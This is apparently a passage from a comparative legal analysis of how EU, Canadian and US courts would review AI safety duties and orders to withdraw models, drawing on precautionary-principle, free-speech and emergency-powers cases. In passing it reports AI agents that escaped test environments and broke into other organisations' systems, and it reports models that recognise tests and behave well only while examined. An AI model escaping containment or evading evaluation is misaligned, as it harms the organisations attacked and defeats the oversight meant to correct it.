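*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is the leading case on how much evidence the precautionary principle requires. Pfizer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in humans. Nobody had proved this, and the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) still upheld the ban. It held that authorities need not wait for harm to occur, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. They must have a scientific assessment that the available data adequately support, and then make a political decision about how much risk is acceptable. They may depart from their experts' advice if they have scientific reasons of at least equal weight.

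*Gowan* (2010) concerned fenarimol, a fungicide that might disrupt hormones. The Commission allowed it only on certain crops and only for 18 months. The Court of Justice upheld the limits, partly because scientists were still developing ways to test for hormone effects. A government could defend limits on AI models in the same way, since methods for measuring dangerous abilities are also immature.

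The most useful precedent for defending the AI Act is *Afton Chemical* (2010), which concerned a limit on MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese. The manufacturer complained that the Parliament and the Council had adopted the limit although the Commission's impact assessment had not recommended it. The Court of Justice answered that the two institutions had considered other scientific evidence, and noted that they could revise the limit as knowledge improved. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models also lacks support from the original impact assessment, and its threshold can also be adjusted.

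Even so, the lorry case showed that the institutions need some evidence. In *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, Neves (2023) makes the related point that urgency alone is not a legitimate reason to restrict companies' rights.

### Reasoned apprehension of harm in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada asks for a "reasoned apprehension of harm". In *Sharpe* (2001), a child pornography case, the government could not prove scientifically that possessing such material leads people to abuse children, and some experts thought it might give some offenders a substitute for abuse. The Court accepted the link to abuse as a reasonable inference, supported by evidence that offenders show the material to children to make abuse seem normal. But it added exceptions for two kinds of private material that posed little risk, such as stories or drawings that people make and keep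 for themselves. A court could similarly uphold a duty on AI developers but exclude models that pose little danger.

In *Harper* (2004), an election spending case, the majority accepted a reasoned fear that wealthy groups could drown out other voices. A judge who shared McLachlin's doubts in that case could object to AI duties in much the same way.

In *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), the Supreme Court of Canada considered uncertainty in a real emergency. The province had barred most non-residents early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, could not enter for her mother's funeral, although officials later reversed their refusal. All nine judges held that the ban limited the right to move within Canada and that the province had justified the limit.

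The province and its supporters asked the Court to add the precautionary principle to the *Oakes* test. BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026) explains that the majority refused because it thought the test already gave governments considerable deference when the evidence is inconclusive. The majority also refused to judge the province with hindsight. Torys' *Supreme Court gives guidance on mobility rights and bilingual Charter interpretation* (2026) says the province's unusually vulnerable population and limited capacity to treat large numbers of patients helped its case.

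According to York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), the trial judge found at the minimal impairment stage that no milder measure would have been an effective substitute. That finding is debatable. In *Mobility, emergencies, constitutional limits*, Adjara (2026) suggests quarantine, testing or compassionate entry as possible alternatives.

*Taylor* helps a government defend AI duties because it accepts action on incomplete science, but the comparison has limits. COVID-19 was already killing people. Mach (2026) reports in *SCC says Newfoundland and Labrador COVID-19 travel ban breached rights* that the majority found the benefits "outweighed the temporary limits on free movement". A duty to test models would be permanent, and Parliament would have more time to study alternatives than a province had in spring 2020. However, the travel ban kept a grieving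 daughter from her family, while a testing duty costs a company money and time.

### Video games and terrorist groups in the United States

American law has no general precautionary principle, and the amount of proof it requires depends heavily on the subject. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on psychologists who had found that children behaved slightly more aggressively after playing. Justice Scalia replied that the studies showed correlation, not causation, and that the effects were about as large as those of watching cartoons. California argued that legislators could make a prediction based on competing studies, but Scalia answered that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" under strict scrutiny because the state bears the risk of uncertainty.

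A year earlier, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court had accepted much less evidence. American groups wanted to teach a Kurdish militant organisation how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The government argued that even peaceful help could free up resources for violence or make the group look legitimate. Chief Justice Roberts relied on findings by Congress and a statement from a State Department official, and wrote that preventing terrorism often calls for informed judgment where concrete evidence is lacking. Breyer dissented, saying the government had offered no real evidence that this teaching would support terrorism.

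*Holder* seems a closer precedent for a duty to stop models from helping terrorists with weapons, but it covered only help that people give in coordination with designated foreign groups, and the Court stressed that independent advocacy remained legal. By contrast, an AI model answers anyone who asks. The Court also deferred to Congress and the executive on foreign affairs, so California and New York would have difficulty claiming the same deference. A federal testing law with detailed findings from security agencies would be easier to defend than SB 53, even if it imposed heavier duties.

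### The evidence a government could offer in 2026

The broadest source is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. Courts in all three systems would give the report weight because it is an independent scientific review supported by more than 30 countries. It would probably be enough to show that the risk is not "purely hypothetical" and to support a reasoned apprehension of harm.

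Developers' own reports are more specific. In a small trial that Anthropic published in May 2025, people using its model Claude Opus 4 scored about 63% on a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, while people with only the internet scored about 25%. Two months later, OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A court should find such reports fairly credible, because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is. There has also been an actual incident, the Hugging Face hack, in which models got out of a test environment and attacked another company.

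This record has gaps. Someone following a written plan for a weapon would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the safety report describes uncertainty about how far these practical barriers still protect the public. A judge applying *Brown* could say that the evidence shows what information models can provide, but not that anyone will use them to kill people.

The evidence that testing works is weaker. The report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well only while developers are examining it. In the Hugging Face case, the trouble started during testing. A government would answer that these problems justify requiring better tests and stronger containment, both of which Article 55 covers. It would still have to show that a legal duty adds something to what companies already do. SB 53's findings support both sides on this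 point, because they acknowledge that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but add that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public.

EU courts normally assess a law's validity on the facts available when the legislature adopted it, so evidence from 2026 would be less useful in a review of Article 55 itself than in a review of later Commission decisions. By contrast, the Supreme Court of Canada said in *Irwin Toy* that a government may use the best evidence currently available to show that its aim is still pressing.

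### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI models create a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. A mandate to test models and reduce their risks would cut the chance to 0.5% and cost developers €300 million a year. A milder rule, which only makes developers publish safety plans and follow them, would cut it to 0.6% and cost them €100 million a year.

The EU's necessity step and the American least-restrictive-means test both require an alternative to be equally effective. The milder rule leaves a risk of 0.6% instead of 0.5%, so it does not qualify, and the mandate passes. But the American government would have to prove that the gap exists, and it might well fail if each estimate could be wrong by 0.2 percentage points. An EU court following *Amazon* would probably accept the legislature's estimate unless it was plainly wrong.

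A Canadian judge would ask whether the milder rule achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner. The milder rule removes 0.4 points of risk, 80% of what the mandate removes, so a judge could reasonably answer yes and strike down the mandate. A judge who followed the Hutterite majority more closely could describe the aim as reducing catastrophic risk as far as possible, and the milder rule would then not achieve it.

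The result of final balancing depends on what the judge compares the mandate with. The mandate removes 0.5 points for €300 million compared with having no law, but only 0.1 points more than the milder rule, for an extra €200 million. Each point of that extra protection costs eight times as much as under the milder rule. Aharon Barak, the Israeli judge whose work McLachlin cited, favoured comparing a law with the milder alternative. In *Beit Sourik* (2004), his court rejected parts of the route of Israel's separation barrier because another route would have given slightly less security with much less harm to Palestinian villagers.

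The size of the catastrophe matters even more. If it would kill 10,000 people, the extra 0.1 points would save ten lives a year on average, at €20 million each, which is more than governments usually spend on safety. If it would kill a million people, the same 0.1 points would save 1,000 lives a year at €200,000 each, and the mandate would look cheap. Nobody knows which death toll is closer to the truth. The cost per life also leaves out part of the burden, such as lawful questions that models refuse to answer.

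If the American government could prove the gap, the mandate would survive strict scrutiny even if the extra benefit were tiny. A Canadian or European court could still strike down such a mandate at final balancing.

### The best case against Article 55

In the EU, a provider's strongest argument would be that the duties restrict lawful output. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice reviewed a rule that required platforms such as YouTube to use their best efforts to keep out uploads that infringe copyright. The Court accepted that large platforms would have to use automatic filters, which limit users' freedom of expression. It upheld the rule because the legislature had added safeguards, including a ban on blocking lawful uploads and a complaints procedure. It warned that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible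 with the EU Charter.

Article 55 has no similar protection for lawful answers. A developer can be fined 3% of its turnover for reducing risk too little but faces no penalty if its model refuses lawful requests, so it will tend to make the model refuse too much.

The provider would also argue that it cannot tell which risks it has to reduce. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights or "society as a whole", which could cover political bias, job losses or almost anything else. The provider would also call the threshold out of date, since California and New York set theirs ten times higher. In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), a case about mad cow disease, the Court of Justice said EU institutions must adapt their rules when new information shows that milder measures can contain a risk.

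The EU would have good replies to most of this. *Poland* also supports letting companies choose their own methods, because this respects their freedom to conduct a business. An upload filter blocks a person's own speech, while a model's refusal only stops one product from answering, and the user can look elsewhere. Judges can also interpret Article 55 narrowly, so that it does not require developers to block lawful answers that pose no serious danger.

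The code limits vagueness by identifying four specific risks, which developers are well placed to find. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that the companies that build models can foresee generic dangers such as malware or help with chemical weapons. Canadian courts strike down a law as vague only if its words give judges no real basis for legal argument. The threshold is harder to defend as technology changes, but it is less rigid because developers can rebut the presumption it creates and the Commission must update it. The code also allows lighter evaluation of a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe.

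EU courts would therefore probably uphold Article 55 as a whole. They would be much more likely to annul a fine for failing to reduce an undefined harm to society, or a Commission decision that in effect required a model to refuse to give lawful political answers.

For a Canadian copy, the government's difficulty would instead be showing why a law like SB 53 would not be enough, even though *Taylor* and *Harper* suggest that a court would accept the danger without conclusive proof. Canada's tobacco advertising ban failed on this point in 1995. Copying the American exception for information that is already public would help the government, because it would leave many lawful answers unrestricted with little loss of safety.

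## Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

An order to withdraw a model ends people's access to it, whereas a duty to test the model may delay its release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require any provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it. The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet, so the closest precedents concern a Russian broadcaster and TikTok.

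### From a request for documents to a recall

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to ask for documents. Under *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an evaluation can include access to the weights and to everything the provider's own employees can reach. *Article 93* covers orders to change a model or take it off the market.

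| Power | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | A stated legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluate the model | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Require risk reduction | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A finding that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
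| Block a model urgently, before opening proceedings | A risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement |
| Fine the provider | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the provider to respond |

The Act calls the measures in Article 93 "requests", but the European Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for ignoring one. For Alphabet, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission must consider proportionality when it sets the amount.

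Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence. The European Commission would probably use them that way, since it calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". However, the text of Article 93 is less strict about the order. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can require risk reduction, but the article does not expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal, a far heavier measure.

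The necessity step would help to fill this gap. If the Commission withdrew a model without first trying a milder measure, the provider could point to the alternatives listed in the Act, whereas Amazon had to devise its own alternatives to the platform duties. The legislature has already accepted that risk reduction can be adequate, so the Commission would have to explain why it was not adequate for this model. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of going further.

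Judges would probably also look more closely at the evidence than they did in Amazon's case. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex assessments, but held that judges must check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusions. Judges could check a prediction that a model will help terrorists in the same way.

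The power to impose an urgent interim ban is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not provide for such a ban. The Commission created it in its implementing regulation, which was supposed to set out procedures. A provider could argue that such a severe limit on its rights needs a basis in the Act itself. The Commission would probably cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases, and add that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

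### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By September 2026 the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, asking how they secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. More serious inquiries concern agents that left their test environments that summer, namely those behind the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Euronext. The AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to an October Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

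On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Whether the Act applies is in dispute. The research exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements and the Commission's comparison of the incidents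 to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good reason to want such a power, but it does not show that the legislature granted one. The exception for real-world testing does not clearly help either, because the companies had not planned to test their models on outsiders' systems. The Commission has a better argument based on providers' duties. It told Soares that providers must manage systemic risk from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

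This also affects the constitutional argument, because Article 52(1) requires a clear legal basis for any limit on a right. A company could argue that it had no fair warning of a fine for conduct that the Act appears to exempt. The Commission would have a stronger case over a missing report. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report about a separate incident in May, as the Act required.

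A withdrawal order would also be poorly suited to a testing accident, because taking a model off the European market does not stop its developer from testing the next one in California. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggested restricting models' internet access until the provider has fixed the safety problems. This alternative would address the danger more directly and leave customers with a product, so a withdrawal order could fail at the necessity step.

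### How a provider reaches the EU courts

A provider can no longer sue to have the AI Act annulled, because companies have only two months to challenge an EU measure and the Act dates from 2024. Even within that time, a company must show that a legislative act concerns it directly and individually. The Court of Justice has interpreted "individually" very narrowly since *Plaumann* (1963), when it held that a clementine importer could not sue because anyone could go into that business. The same reasoning could apply to providers of models above the computation threshold, since anyone with enough money could train one.

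The practical route is for a provider to wait for a decision addressed to it and challenge that decision. According to Mishcon's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. The General Court would hear the case first. The provider could add a plea of illegality, which asks the judges to disregard a provision of the Act because it is unlawful. Amazon used this plea when it challenged its designation, and the Commission's appeal disputes the plea's scope. If the Commission wins that point, a provider may have to wait for a decision that applies the duty it objects to.

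The third route is through national courts, which cannot declare an EU law invalid but can refer the question to the Court of Justice, as the English High Court did for the tobacco companies. A software firm might sue a model provider for withholding the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the provider could respond that the duty is invalid. Such disputes will probably be rare, because only the Commission enforces the model duties. A company also cannot use this route if it could clearly have brought its challenge within the two-month deadline.

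None of these actions suspends an order automatically. The provider has to ask for a suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Amazon obtained a suspension of its advertising repository duty in September 2023, but the Vice-President of the Court of Justice overturned it six months later because it could delay the law's benefits for years. The judges have wider powers over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them.

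### Taking a Russian channel off the air

*RT France v Council* (2022) shows how EU judges review an order that completely bans a source of information. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council of the EU banned the distribution of several Russian state-backed channels, initially until 31 July. RT France, a news channel based near Paris, could sue directly because the measure named it. It argued that the Council had given it no hearing, violated its freedom of expression and prevented it from doing business.

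The General Court rejected all of RT France's arguments. It accepted that the urgency allowed the Council to act without a prior hearing. RT France argued that the ban was unnecessary because the Council could have banned particular content or required an on-screen warning. The court found that these measures would have been less effective, and that blocking selected content on a rolling news channel was practically impossible. It also found that the ban respected the essence of free expression because it was temporary and reversible, and RT France could still make programmes and distribute them outside the EU.

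The judges examined examples of the channel's broadcasts before accepting that it had systematically supported the invasion, but they left little room for a milder measure. The Commission could use the same reasoning against a chatbot, which also produces its content live. But a provider can test a filter in advance and measure how often it fails, so the Commission should not be able to dismiss filters as impractical without evidence. A permanent recall would also be harder to defend on this precedent, because the ban had an end date, though the Council later extended it.

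An American court would almost certainly have treated the ban on RT as viewpoint discrimination. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a much milder rule that required people to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court held that recipients in the United States had a right to receive it.

### TikTok and the rule against prior restraint

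Yet in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the same court unanimously upheld a law that could have closed a platform with 170 million American users. Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The government argued that China could use the app to collect Americans' data and secretly manipulate what they saw.

The Court relied on the first, which was unrelated to the content of anyone's videos. It assumed that the law burdened expression and applied intermediate scrutiny. TikTok proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a detailed security agreement. The justices said the government did not have to choose the least restrictive means, and deferred to officials' view that they could not reliably monitor such an agreement. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would survive strict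 scrutiny anyway. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while ByteDance arranged a sale.

An American order based on what a model tells people would have to meet a much stricter standard. American courts presume that a prior restraint, an official order that forbids expression before it takes place, is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that a judge had used to shut down a scandal newspaper. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

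The presumption has limits. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal trial judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. A government trying to stop the release of a model that can provide weapons information would probably cite the decision, but one trial judge's preliminary order is weak precedent.

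*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) would be more useful. New York had closed an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court saw no free-speech problem, since the closure punished conduct that had nothing to do with books. An order to switch off an agent because it had broken into computers would resemble this closure, but an order to withdraw a chatbot because it explains how to break into computers would not, since it would target the chatbot's output.

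### Canada's TikTok order and the *Doré* test

In November 2024 the Canadian government ordered TikTok to wind up its Canadian company after a national security review under the Investment Canada Act. Canadians could still use the app. TikTok challenged the order in the Federal Court, arguing that it was unreasonable and grossly disproportionate. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that the risks from the app would remain while the government would find it harder to hold the company accountable. His objection concerns suitability, meaning whether the order would serve its purpose, which is considered before whether a milder measure would do. In January 2026 the court set the order aside and sent the matter back to the minister for a new review, without a reasoned ruling on whether the order had been justified.

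If a court had reviewed the order's effect on expression, it would have used the approach from *Doré v. Barreau du Québec* (2012), which Canadian courts apply to decisions about one person or company. The full *Oakes* test applies to laws. Gilles Doré, a lawyer, had written a judge a private letter calling him loathsome and arrogant, and his professional body disciplined him. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the decision and held that judges should ask whether the decision-maker struck a reasonable balance between the Charter right and the aims of the statute, with some deference to the decision-maker's expertise.

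A weaker form of minimal impairment still applies. In *Law Society of British Columbia v. Trinity Western University* (2018), the majority wrote that a decision is unreasonable if another reasonably open option would have limited the right less and still sufficiently served the statute's aims. A provider could argue that staged access or better containment was such an option. Two dissenting judges, Suzanne Côté and Russell Brown, objected that *Doré* weakens the state's burden of justifying limits on rights. Their criticism is especially strong here because courts review a general rule more strictly than an order closing down one speaker, even though the order can do more harm.

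In the litigation over the Emergencies Act, the courts applied that stricter test, *Oakes*, because the emergency measures were general rules. In February 2022 the federal government declared an emergency to end the "Freedom Convoy" protests, which opposed pandemic rules and had occupied central Ottawa and blocked border crossings. It banned assemblies likely to disturb the peace and had banks freeze protesters' accounts.

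In 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court held that the government had acted unreasonably and breached the Charter. The ban on assemblies failed the minimal impairment step because it covered the whole country and milder measures were available. Police had already cleared the most important border bridge under ordinary law. The ban also exposed people to prosecution for standing peacefully in the crowd. The rules on freezing bank accounts failed partly because they required no objective standard for banks to apply first. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in January 2026, and the government has taken the case to the Supreme Court of Canada.

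If the ruling stands, a Canadian government that suspended every frontier model after one laboratory's accident would have to explain why it did not act against that laboratory alone. *Taylor*, the ruling on the pandemic travel ban, would still help a government facing a danger that scientists do not yet understand. But the convoy rulings suggest that a government must still use the powers it already has, even when the situation is urgent.

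### Where the gap would be widest

Suppose regulators in all three places order the same chatbot off the market because it explains how to make a pathogen more contagious. The American order would probably face the presumption against prior restraint. The EU order would go through ordinary proportionality review, though after *RT France* the courts might give the Commission considerable deference if the order was urgent and temporary. The Canadian order would only need to strike a reasonable balance. The three systems would probably differ more over an order like this than over any of the testing or disclosure duties.

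If a regulator restricts or withdraws a model because the model broke into hospitals' computers, American judges would probably treat the order as a response to conduct, or apply intermediate scrutiny as they did to TikTok. The European Commission could then have a harder case than an American regulator, because the Commission would have to show that better containment would not work equally well and the American regulator would not. A Canadian minister would also have to consider better containment. This could reverse the usual ranking, in which American review is the strictest.

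The timing of court review may matter as much as the legal test. In an American prior-restraint case, the government has to justify the restraint quickly or lose it. In the EU and Canada, the order normally stays in force unless the provider persuades a judge to suspend it. Canada's tobacco companies failed to get new packaging rules suspended in 1994, a year before they won their case. A model kept off the market for a year may have little commercial value left when the court rules.
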